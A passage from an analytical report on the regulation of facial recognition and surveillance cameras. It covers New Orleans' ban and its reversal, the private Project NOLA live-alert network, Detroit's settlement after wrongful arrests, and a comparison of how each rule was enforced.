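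The government moved to dismiss the case in March 2026, and Judge Sara Ellis set July 30 for her ruling. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security* (2026) still listed the suit as ongoing in its November 1 docket update. Minnesota has filed a parallel suit. If the states win on the biometric claims, it will be because federal agents exceeded the powers Congress gave them, and the decision could protect people in cities that never passed a ban.

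### Votes against license plate cameras

In the fall of 2026, some cities acted against the cameras themselves. Tempe became the first city in Arizona to ban automated license plate readers, the kind of equipment Flock Safety sells (De Young, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*). A month later, on November 16, San Diego's council voted against its surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*). These cameras track cars and don't identify faces, but they raise a similar problem because they record everyone who drives past.

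It is easier to verify that a city has removed equipment, or ended the contract for it, than that its police are following a rule about searches. Anyone can see whether a camera is still on its pole, but a face search leaves a trace only in a log or inbox. A city without cameras also has no plate records for a neighboring force or a federal agency to search, so the decision limits people whom the council can't regulate. The city's own officers may still be able to ask a neighboring force for plate records, as Austin's detectives did for face searches.

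## New Orleans: a ban, its reversal and a private camera network

For about two years, New Orleans police received live face recognition alerts from Project NOLA, a private nonprofit that scans people on the street. Officers in San Francisco and Austin had gotten around city bans by asking neighboring police forces to run searches. Reporters could request those forces' records, but a nonprofit does not have to answer such requests.

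### The ban of 2020

City officials denied for years that the police used face recognition. According to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech*, a local news site revealed in November 2020 that detectives were getting searches through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. Early that month the city had told civil liberties lawyers that the department "does not employ facial recognition software," which was true only in that other agencies ran it. The ACLU obtained a 2018 email in which the state police explained how to request a search. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known that his officers had access.

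The city council passed a ban that December by six votes to one. City officials could no longer "obtain, retain, possess, access, sell, or use" face recognition or information derived from it. They could still use face recognition evidence from someone else, but only if no city official had asked for it or known it was being produced. That condition would have ruled out most of what the police did later.

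### The reversal of 2022

Homicide reports then rose 67% from one two-year period to the next, according to Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*. Ferguson said the police needed the technology to solve the killings. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and a coalition of businesses and local groups pressed the council to lift the ban. Jason Williams, who had helped write the ban as a council member and was now district attorney, told his former colleagues that face recognition "could be an amazing tool."

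On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 listed crimes, Insurance Journal reported. In the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022), the mayor called the technology a "force multiplying tool." The ACLU of Louisiana warned that neither the ordinance nor the police guidelines ensured that the public would learn of violations or that victims would have a remedy.

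Three council members who had opposed the change, Helena Moreno, JP Morrell and Leslie Harris, proposed safeguards the next month. Their draft required a judge or magistrate commissioner to approve each facial recognition request, and officers to swear that they had tried every other way of identifying the person. The criminal court's judges objected that nobody had shown them how the technology worked. According to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition*, the council dropped the requirement for a judge's approval, invited the court to join a working group, and passed the rest 6 to 0. The ordinance required the police to report their requests and any resulting arrests every quarter, and barred them from using the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

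### Few searches and fewer arrests

Under these rules, a detective with a picture of an unknown suspect sent it to a state-run center in Baton Rouge. Trained examiners compared it with a database and returned a match only if at least two of them agreed.

Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) gave the first figures. Police made 15 requests between October 2022 and July 2023, 14 of them about Black men and one about a Black woman. They canceled one after identifying the suspect another way, and the department refused another because it concerned identity fraud, which the policy did not cover. The other 13 searches produced five matches, two of which the council's consultant described as bad. In a third case, a homicide, police arrested someone else and noted that the man the software had picked was not in the area. The other two cases were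 still open.

The Office of the Consent Decree Monitor (2024), which a federal court had appointed to oversee reform of the department, audited these searches in December 2023. It counted 19 requests that year, one of which helped investigators. The monitor found that officers had tried in good faith to follow the policy, but several said they were reluctant to ask for another search because the searches were slow and seldom found anyone.

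The ordinance's supporters and critics now had figures on police use of face recognition, and the critics thought the figures supported their view. Moreno's chief of staff wrote that people who had called face recognition key to solving violent crime "were wrong." Harris said it was not one of the department's main tools. The monitor, too, inferred that officers were not using it heavily. But the figures covered only requests to the state center, and officers had been getting face recognition alerts from Project NOLA for months.

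### How Project NOLA's alerts worked

Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded Project NOLA in 2009. Businesses, churches and residents host its cameras, and staff watch the feeds from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. About 200 of its roughly 5,000 cameras can recognize faces, most of them in the French Quarter and nearby business areas. According to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025), Lagarde began adding the facial recognition cameras in early 2023, after a local woman left the group $87,000. He has told other outlets that the system started in 2022.

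Project NOLA put names and photographs of wanted people on a watch list, and the cameras checked every face they captured against the list. When the software found a match, it sent the person's name and location to an app on individual officers' phones. The officers looked the person up, went to the location and tried to make an arrest. They could not edit the list or run searches themselves. Project NOLA staff could also use a face to find stored video of that person from the previous 30 days.

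It is unclear who is on the list. In 2023 the group wrote on Facebook that its database held more than 30,000 "local suspected and known criminals." By December 2025 its "hot lists" held about 250 people, according to *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans*, an NPR report carried by Michigan Public. Lagarde told the local television station WDSU, in *Face Value*, that the group scans only for people with felony warrants. But he told NPR that he also tracks some people on his own initiative because they seem to be involved in serious crime.

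As with the casino's list of cheats, more names mean more false alerts. Project NOLA's false match rate is not public. If it were one in a million, checking 50,000 faces a day against a list of 250 people would produce about 12 false alerts a day, and a list of 30,000 would produce about 1,500. Lagarde says there are hundreds of hits on busy days. Outsiders cannot tell how many are correct.

### Which rules the police seem to have broken

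In 2024 a detective looking for a man who had snatched a phone sent Lagarde still pictures from a city camera. Project NOLA searched its video for the man's clothes, found better pictures of his face and used face recognition to suggest a name. The detective checked the name against photographs on social media and got an arrest warrant. Lagarde then added the man to the watch list. A few days later the cameras detected him in the French Quarter and alerted the police, who arrested him. The police report mentioned Lagarde's help but not the face recognition.

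| | Search under the 2022 rules | Project NOLA alert |
|---|---|---|
| Whose face the software scans | One suspect's, from a still picture | That of everyone who passes a camera |
| Which cases | 39 listed crimes and missing persons | Whatever puts someone on the group's list |
| Who checks the match | At least two trained examiners | The officer who gets the alert |
| Report to the council | Every quarter | None |

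The network conflicted most clearly with the ordinance's ban on using face recognition as a "surveillance tool" to follow people in public places, because its cameras checked every passer-by until a wanted person appeared. Police also bypassed the state examiners and left the alerts out of their reports to the council. The council had limited the technology to violent crime, but at least four of the people police arrested with the network's help faced only nonviolent charges.

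The police had a partial defense. According to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, the ordinance let investigators ask a third party for face recognition evidence about a specific crime, and use evidence that someone volunteered. Williams, the district attorney, compared an alert to a tip from a neighbor who sees a crime from her window. The comparison works best for tips that nobody asked for. In the phone case the detective had started the exchange, and Post reporters found many others in which officers went to Lagarde for help. The cameras also compared everyone who passed with a list of wanted people, which a neighbor doesn't do.

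According to Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, the department later dismissed complaints from Matthew Wollenweber, a computer security engineer, about officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA. It said such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Under that reading, the ordinance would restrict very little, since police don't run the software at the state center either.

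### Out of reach of public records law

Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real-time facial recognition legislation* points out that public records laws don't apply to Project NOLA, because it is not a government agency and has no contract with the city. Residents therefore can't use those laws to demand its watch list or error rate. The city's chief public defender, Danny Engelberg, said that Project NOLA also has no duty to share information about matches that could be critical evidence at trial. Most of the police reports didn't mention face recognition, so many defendants had no reason to ask for that information.

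The group is still closely tied to the police. The department let it install cameras on city property, and the emails its officers sent to Lagarde are public records even if his own files are not. Wollenweber obtained thousands of pages that way. He also found that Project NOLA had shared videos of suspects through folders that anyone with the link could open, and that most of its cameras had predictable passwords.

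Lagarde argues that his system is more accountable than a government one, because a host who loses trust in it can unplug the camera. But people walking past a Bourbon Street bar have no say in whether its owner keeps the camera on. The police also depend on Lagarde's goodwill. In September 2025 he cut off their remote access to the cameras in a dispute with the mayor over the release of videos, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans crime camera network limits police over video release policy*. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick, Ferguson's successor, said of Project NOLA, "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise."

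### How the breach came to light

Lagarde had publicized some of the system's successes on Facebook, and he said Kirkpatrick had once assured him that the alerts complied with department policy. Post reporters began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025 and compared the Facebook posts with police reports and court files. In early April, a police captain flagged the alerts as a possible problem during a review. It isn't clear whether the reporters' requests prompted him.

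Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts first in the district that includes the French Quarter and later across the city. She wrote to Project NOLA on April 8 that the alerts had to stay off until she was sure they met "all the requirements of the law and policies." The Post published its investigation in May. Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed and how often the matches were wrong. The results do not seem to be public.

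The quarterly reports were the council's main check on the police, but they made the breach harder to see. Police filed a form only when they sent a picture to the state, so the reports made it look as if officers hardly used face recognition. The monitor's section on the technology, based on the same requests to the state, did not mention Project NOLA.

The pause covered only the automatic alerts to city officers. Project NOLA staff still got them, and Lagarde said they passed suspects' locations to police by phone, text and email. State police and federal agencies, which a city ordinance does not bind, kept receiving alerts directly. When ten men escaped from the city jail on May 16, 2025, the cameras spotted two of them in the French Quarter less than ten minutes after the state police sent the escapees' details, and officers caught one, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S.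 city to use live AI facial recognition camera network* (2025).

### The plan to make it legal

Kirkpatrick then asked the council to loosen the rules. Council members Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green had written an ordinance that would have allowed live face recognition, including by approved outside groups. An undated draft of the police department's policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, suggests how this might have worked. Officers could use the technology to find someone with an arrest warrant, a missing person or a suspect in one of the listed crimes, or to prevent serious violence. They would need a lieutenant's written approval in most cases, and could not search for people solely to enforce immigration law. They would also have to log every request to "any outside entity," which would have closed the gap in the reports.

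Critics saw the plan as a reward for breaking the rules. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025), by a fellow at the privacy group EPIC, argued that police who could not follow modest limits should lose the technology and that the council should bring back the 2020 ban.

The council postponed the matter several times, and Thomas withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* reported that his mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement. Kirkpatrick preferred a network run by the city, but that plan stalled over a similar fear. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said no city ordinance could protect people if state or federal officials took over a system the city had built. Without a clearer ban on using Project NOLA, she added, "we've defaulted to a private model."

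### Where matters stand in late 2026

Emails show that officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025, seven months into the pause. That month he told one detective that he had "reactivated your account." In December he said that Project NOLA still sent the police "unsolicited" tips about people it knew they were looking for. Wollenweber has received no records from after November, so police use of the network since then is hard to establish. The network was still running in August 2026, and its website advertised alarms for any "known shoplifter or blacklisted person," according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*.

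The 2022 ordinance seems to still be in force. Moreno, who opposed lifting the ban, is now mayor. On August 31, 2026, her administration said it would not apply for a federal grant program that pays for high-tech policing in cities that cooperate with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*). That month the council also voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). Such reports work better for drones the department flies itself than for a service someone else runs.

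The cameras would still scan everyone on Bourbon Street even if every city officer obeyed the ordinance, because it limits only what city officials may do with face recognition. Portland's ban also covers private businesses, but a New Orleans bar owner can put a face-scanning camera over his door without violating the city's ordinance.

### Does it reduce crime?

The police case starts with the poor results of the official route. Between October 2022 and May 2025, searches through the state center helped in only one case that led to an arrest. Project NOLA credited its cameras with a role in at least 34 arrests since early 2023, and Lagarde said he publicized only a small fraction of its matches. For a department short of officers, an alert that a wanted man is on a particular corner is very useful. "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert," Kirkpatrick told a council committee,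 according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. She called the jailbreak "the exact reason" the technology was critical.

Nobody has verified the 34 arrests, because the city does not track them and Project NOLA does not publish its cases in full. A police sergeant, David Barnes, said Lagarde sometimes overstated the technology's role. Still, the jailbreak and the phone case make it hard to doubt that the alerts helped catch some people, though that does not establish whether they made the city safer.

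The best evidence that police face recognition reduces violence is *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), a study of 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compared crime trends in cities after they adopted the technology with trends over the same years in cities that had not. Felony violence and homicide fell more in the cities that adopted it, especially early adopters, and the study found no increase in over-policing or in racial disparities in arrests for violent crime.

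The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. If cities that bought face recognition also hired more detectives or bought other tools, the software's estimated effect may include the effects of those changes. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a University of Virginia student thesis that also compares cities, discusses why results might be statistically insignificant, so the effect may not be easy to reproduce.

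The larger study also provides little evidence about New Orleans. Its data end before Project NOLA began using face recognition, and American police have almost always used the technology to identify someone in a photograph after a crime, not to watch a street. The findings are therefore more relevant to the searches at the state center. Even if those searches reduce violence on average, 19 a year could hardly have had much effect on the city's murder rate.

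Local crime figures are also hard to interpret. Project NOLA says its cameras cut gun violence by 80% in one very dangerous area. Murders fell 39% in New Orleans in 2024, against 23% nationally, according to *New Orleans AI surveillance cameras*, an article in the student newspaper The Tulane Hullabaloo. But killings had also risen unusually fast in the city, and a larger drop often follows such a spike. The national decline continued in 2025, when the homicide rate probably reached its lowest level since at least 1900, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime Trends in U.S. Cities*. Most of the cities in that report had no live face recognition. Researchers quoted in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026) point to the return of local government workers after the pandemic and to federal money for violence prevention.

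London's police run live face recognition themselves and say it contributed to the city's record-low murder rate in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. They also credit better murder investigations and a crackdown on organized crime, and have not separated the effects of the three.

Researchers could use the pause in New Orleans to test whether the alerts deterred violence. They could compare crime near the 200 face recognition cameras with crime near Project NOLA's ordinary ones, before and after April 2025. If the alerts were a deterrent, violence in the areas with face recognition should have increased relative to the other areas after the pause. The test would be rough because phone tips and alerts to the state police continued. It would also require the dates and locations of the alerts, and the ACLU says the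 police reportedly did not keep records of them. Project NOLA may have those records, but it has no obligation to release them.

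## Detroit: a wrongful arrest and a settlement on police procedure

Detroit police kept face recognition but accepted rules on what they may do with a match. The rules came from the settlement of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom officers arrested in 2020 for a theft he was not involved in.

### From a blurred still to an arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man in a baseball cap spent two minutes in a Shinola store in Detroit and stole five watches. The security camera filmed him from above, and the brim of his cap hid much of his face. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives Williams's account of what happened next. The city settled without admitting liability, so no court tested that account, but the police chief at the time conceded that the picture was blurry and called the detective's work "clearly sloppy."

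A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, yet police did nothing with the case for five months. In March 2019 a detective sent a still from the video to the Michigan State Police for a face search, which returned Williams's name from an expired driver's license photo. His newer license photo was also on file but did not come up as a likely match, which should have raised doubts. The report carried a warning in capitals that the result was only a lead and not probable cause, the reasonable ground for suspicion that police need for an arrest.

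Detective Donald Bussa took over that May. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so he showed six photographs to a contractor who handled theft prevention for the store. She had seen the thief only in the same video, and another detective had told her that face recognition had found a match. She compared the photographs with a still she had brought and picked Williams while Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood close by.

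Bussa wrote the warrant request the same day. He described the search result as a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. None of his supervisors were in the office, so a sergeant who worked in timekeeping signed it. A prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant in August.

The next month the department barred face searches in nonviolent theft cases, but nobody withdrew the warrant. On January 9, 2020, officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. He had been driving home from work at the time of the theft. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

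According to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy. He sued in April 2021, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024).

### What each rule is meant to fix

The rules are in an agreement attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The most important one bars police from arresting someone or requesting a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up. Police must also have other reliable evidence, such as phone records or DNA, and they need some independent evidence before they may hold the line-up.

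This rule matters because the wrong matches from a face search tend to be lookalikes, which makes a line-up a poor check on them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victim picks the criminal out of a line-up 80% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 5% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. If police found the suspect by ordinary means, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by 16 (80 divided by 5). If they found him by a face search, it multiplies the odds by only 1.6 (80 divided by 50). The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls this kind of line-up "rigged."

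The other rules address the remaining mistakes in Williams's case.

| What went wrong | Rule |
|---|---|
| The still was dark and blurred | Examiners must reject unsuitable pictures and describe the flaws of those they use |
| The match was to an old photo and not to a newer one | The report must give the photo's date and list other photos of the same person in the database |
| Nobody in Detroit reviewed the match | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off |
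| The contractor had seen only the video | Only people who saw the suspect in person may view a line-up |
| She knew about the match, and Bussa stood nearby | An officer who does not know who the suspect is shows the photos one at a time and may not mention face recognition |
| A timekeeping sergeant approved a misleading warrant request | The search report goes with the request, and two commanders must approve in writing |
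| Bussa had no training in face recognition | Officers must complete training before they request a search |

The policy also forbids live face recognition, searches run from phones, and searches to check immigration status. An officer who breaks the policy faces dismissal. The department also had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023, and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

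### Porcha Woodruff's arrest and lawsuit

Some of these safeguards already existed in 2023 but failed to protect Porcha Woodruff. A man in Detroit had reported that a woman he spent several hours with had helped someone carjack him. A face search on a gas station still of a woman in a hat produced 73 candidates, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). An investigator chose Woodruff from them, a second analyst reviewed his choice and a manager confirmed it. The victim then picked her from a line-up that used an eight-year-old mug shot instead of the photo from the search.

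Police arrested Woodruff on February 16, 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. The officer in charge saw at once that Woodruff was not the woman in the video, but said she could not disregard a valid warrant. Woodruff spent the day in custody and then went to the hospital with contractions. The charges ended on March 7.

Police had used a real eyewitness and had two people check the match, but they had no evidence against Woodruff apart from that match and the line-up. The day before the line-up, a man they had caught driving the stolen car had told them that the woman they were looking for was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad.

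After Woodruff sued in August 2023, the department blamed the line-up and changed its procedures, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Williams's settlement in 2024 put the change under court supervision.

Woodruff lost her own case in August 2025, when Judge Judith Levy ruled for the officer despite calling the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons." Because a magistrate had signed the warrant, Woodruff had to show that the officer had knowingly or recklessly misled him on something important. The officer hadn't known about the pregnancy, and Levy found that the officer had no duty to investigate further when she knew of nothing that cleared Woodruff.

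The ACLU had filed a brief arguing that the face search tainted the line-up, but Woodruff's lawyer declined to adopt the argument, so Levy did not rule on it. She added that the officer would probably have had qualified immunity anyway. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless earlier cases gave them fair warning that their conduct was unconstitutional, and nobody had cited such a case on face recognition. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

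### Nine searches in a year

Detroit's police now hardly use facial recognition, based on figures from the local news site BridgeDetroit and from Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

| Year | Face searches by Detroit police |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

The department credits the new rules for the drop. The timing supports this, since most of the drop came in 2024, when the settlement took effect, although the 2023 change to line-ups and the bad publicity from Woodruff's case probably helped too. Officers could have asked the state police to run searches instead, but the department says it includes those searches in its reports to Detroit's Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees it. BridgeDetroit tried to check this with the state police, who asked for $1,000 to produce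 the records.

About 60% of the searches in 2020 produced a possible match. In 2025 only one of nine did. Examiners may now be rejecting weaker resemblances, but nine searches are too few to tell. All nine searches were for Black men. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists no searches that violated policy that year, but the department is reporting on itself.

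The audit was due within 180 days of the settlement. In the spring of 2026, a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that it was complete but did not provide a summary. Its findings do not seem to be public, and the agreement requires the department to notify only prosecutors. The department has no figures on how many arrests or convictions have followed face searches, so it is hard to tell what Detroit lost by cutting back on the searches.

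Two other people have sued the city. Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in 2019 even though he had tattoos that the suspect lacked, received $110,000 in August 2024 in *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (Kamani, 2026). LaDonna Crutchfield sued over her January 2024 arrest, which came five months before the settlement on police procedure. Detroit denies that face recognition played any part in her arrest, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Woman says Detroit police wrongly arrested her based on facial recognition*. No wrongful arrests from a Detroit face search are publicly known since the settlement, but police have run so few searches that this is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

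### Known wrongful arrests across the country

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) reports that American police are known to have wrongfully arrested 15 people because of false face matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026. Counts vary with what each organization accepts as documented.

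Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, published by the ACLU, lists names and dates for 14 of the arrests, three of which took place in 2025.

- Police in New York City arrested Trevis Williams in April, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.
- US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota. She spent about six months in jail and sued for $10 million in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).
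- Police in Orlando, Florida, arrested Beau Burgess in August.

More cases came to light in 2026. In June, reporters revealed that the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, had wrongly arrested a North Carolina man, who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. In November, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to sue over his 2024 arrest for check fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank. Kentucky is not among the states the ACLU listed in June, so his case probably brings the total to at least 16.

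The true number is almost certainly higher. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that police seldom have to disclose that a face search led them to a suspect. Some innocent people may therefore never learn why police arrested them. Several years ago, the ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit* estimated that at least a quarter of the 18,000 US law enforcement agencies had access to face recognition. The ACLU's June count included police in only ten states, which suggests that there are cases elsewhere that have not become public.

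Kimberlee Williams's case shows how easily the use of face recognition can go unnoticed. Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a national email list of police and private investigators, and someone on it ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county about the software but told police in the other two only that someone had "recognized" her, so those detectives may not have known that face recognition was involved. The ACLU added her to its list almost five years after her arrest.

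Police arrested at least seven of the 14 people after a line-up based on the facial recognition match, a practice Detroit now forbids. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, officers just compared the two pictures themselves and thought they looked alike.

### How the rules compare with a ban

San Francisco and Minneapolis forbid their police to ask for face searches. Detroit allows them when officers have a still picture of someone they reasonably suspect of a violent crime or a serious home invasion. Detectives may also ask the state police to run a search, with a supervisor's approval and a record of the request. The police commissioners can therefore count these outsourced searches.

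Detroit's experience gives some support to Daniel Castro's argument that cities should regulate police use of facial recognition instead of prohibiting it. Detroit police made 100 searches in 2023 and nine in 2025, not far above the one or two a year that Minneapolis is known to have made after its ban. A Detroit detective with a murder suspect's picture can still lawfully search for him, and so has less reason to ask a friend in another department to run the search.

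But Detroit's approach depends more on supervisors than a ban does. Its rules require several people to judge, case by case, whether the picture is good enough and whether the other evidence is independent. They could easily sign without looking, as the sergeant in Williams's case may have done. In Woodruff's case, a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate all approved the warrant. Careful review is feasible with nine searches a year but would be harder with 136. The rules also do nothing for people who object to police searching their license or booking photos at all. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, praised Detroit's policies as the best in the nation but told BridgeDetroit that the number of searches should be zero.

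A warning that a match is only a lead isn't enough. Williams's search report had one, and so did the policy of the police department in Florence, Kentucky, whose detective arrested Osorio. Detroit's rules are stronger because they specify what other evidence police need and who has to check it.

Detroit's rules are also easier to enforce than the bans, at least for now. Until June 28, 2028, Williams can ask the federal court to order the city to comply, and the city may not weaken the protections. Only the parties can enforce the agreement, so other people arrested in breach of the rules can't use it. After that date, the police commissioners could loosen the policy, much as the New Orleans council lifted its ban. Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has written a similar limit on face matches and line-ups into state law, which should last longer and covers every police department in the state.

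A wrongly arrested person must otherwise rely on the Constitution, as Woodruff did. The Kentucky ruling may help, because Judge S. Chad Meredith held that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused the detective qualified immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Officers elsewhere will find it harder to claim they had no warning. But a victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, so a court could still treat her match as corroborated. Only the Detroit rule and laws like Indiana's directly state that a line-up is not enough corroboration.

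## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets the cases side by side. Shops and venues take three rows because they faced three different rules.

| Case and rule | Whom it bound | Who could enforce it | How the scanning or breach came to light | What changed | Where the use moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint clocks: Illinois consent law | Private employers | Anyone scanned | Workers knew about the scanner and had signed nothing | More consent forms, probably, but the clocks mostly stayed | Nowhere known |
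| Photo tagging: Illinois and Texas consent laws | Facebook and Google | Users in Illinois, the attorney general in Texas | The feature was public | Facebook closed its system everywhere, and other companies withheld features | States without such laws |
| Clearview AI: 2022 order in Illinois | Clearview | The groups that sued | The New York Times | Clearview lost almost all private customers | Police elsewhere and federal agencies |
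| Suppliers: Illinois consent law | Companies that control the data | Anyone scanned | Workers and customers sued over products they had used | Some suppliers paid, and others have a reason to avoid holding data | Customers' own devices |
| Rite Aid: FTC order | Rite Aid | The FTC | Reuters reporters | Rite Aid had switched the cameras off three years earlier | Nowhere known |
| Madison Square Garden: New York City sign law | Shops and venues | Customers | Guards turned lawyers away | Some businesses put up signs, and scanning went on | It had no need to move |
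| Portland: ban | Businesses and city staff | People affected | Customers of one store chain | Ring withheld its feature, but the chain allegedly kept scanning | Nowhere known |
| San Francisco and Austin: police bans | City staff | Mainly the cities themselves | A required report in San Francisco, reporters in Austin | Few known searches | Neighboring police and an intelligence center |
| New Orleans: ban, then limits | City staff | Mainly the city itself | Reporters | Police paused live alerts, but officers still sent photographs | Project NOLA, a private nonprofit |
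| Detroit: settlement | City police | Robert Williams, in federal court | A wrongful arrest led to the rules, and no breach is known since | Searches fell from 100 in 2023 to nine in 2025 | State police, whose searches Detroit says it counts |

### Public and private users

The Illinois Act binds private companies and exempts state and local agencies. Most city bans do the reverse. A Chicago detective can search mug shots by face without anyone's consent, but a Chicago shop can't scan its customers' faces without their consent. San Francisco bars its police from using facial recognition but lets shops use it. Portland is the only place in the table that restricts both.

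The Illinois exemption for government seems to affect which lawsuits are filed. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 suits under the Act that reached federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. Only 1% of them involved iris scans, although an earlier study found that iris scans made up 13% of the biometrics used to check identity between 2004 and 2016. This is probably because governments are the main users of iris scanners, for immigration control and policing. The comparison is loose because the two percentages measure different things over different years.

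City bans also cover little territory. MacMillan cites a trade association's count of 21 cities or counties, plus Vermont, that had voted by May 2024 to prohibit police use of facial recognition. The country has about 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so a detective in a city with a ban usually has several neighboring agencies without one.

A private body that helps the police can fall outside both kinds of law. Clearview relied on the Illinois exemption for government contractors, and Project NOLA was beyond the reach of an ordinance that covered only city officials. But Illinois law would probably have covered Project NOLA, because it is a private entity without a city contract, and it could never have obtained written consent from everyone on Bourbon Street. Its lawyers might have argued that the exemption should still apply because it was, in effect, working for the police.

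### Who found the breaches

No regulator discovered the scanning in any of the ten cases. Reporters exposed it at Clearview, Rite Aid, Austin and New Orleans, and Facebook's feature was public long before Texas sued.

San Francisco comes closest to having a working official system for detecting violations. Its ordinance requires the police to report on their surveillance tools, and the department's list of those reports includes an addendum on facial recognition for 2022. But the five searches became news only after Brian Hofer, who runs the watchdog group Secure Justice, gave the document to MacMillan. Hofer said the department "is not taking the facial recognition ban seriously."

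People have long used public records laws to examine police use of face recognition. Tampa's police began using live face recognition in a busy neighborhood in 2001, and the ACLU obtained the system's logs under Florida's records law. According to Stanley, the logs showed that the system had made many errors and had not identified anyone in the police database. The department then admitted that it had stopped using the software months earlier. Project NOLA does not have to answer public records requests.

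People discover violations for themselves only when they can see the scan. Workers can see that a time clock is scanning their fingerprints, but shoppers usually can't see that a camera is scanning their faces. This is probably a large part of why the Illinois courts have so many suits about clocks and so few about shop cameras.

Other kinds of algorithm follow a similar pattern. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against systems that included chatbots, hiring software and tools for allocating benefits. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing software for more than a year before the public learned about it from a report. Oregon's human services department spent four years piloting a tool for predicting child maltreatment, and halted it two weeks after an Associated Press story.

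### The size and the likelihood of a penalty

A violator's expected cost under a rule is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Texas law set the largest penalty, up to $25,000 per violation, but for 13 years the chance of paying it was zero.

Illinois shows how much the chance of enforcement matters. *Clarifying Biometric Privacy Rights* (Ferrero, 2025) quotes a federal judge who said in 2015, seven years after the Act passed, that he was "unaware of any judicial interpretation of the statute." Fensom and colleagues counted 12 suits in federal court in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The Act's dollar amounts were the same in both years, but in between, the Illinois Supreme Court decided in the Six Flags case that plaintiffs did not have to prove harm beyond the violation itself. Biometric products were also spreading, but that is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold rise in two years.

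A large payment does not always deter a company either. Hartzog notes that Facebook's share price rose 2% after the FTC announced a $5 billion privacy fine in 2019. Investors may have expected something worse, but they did not treat the fine as a threat to the business.
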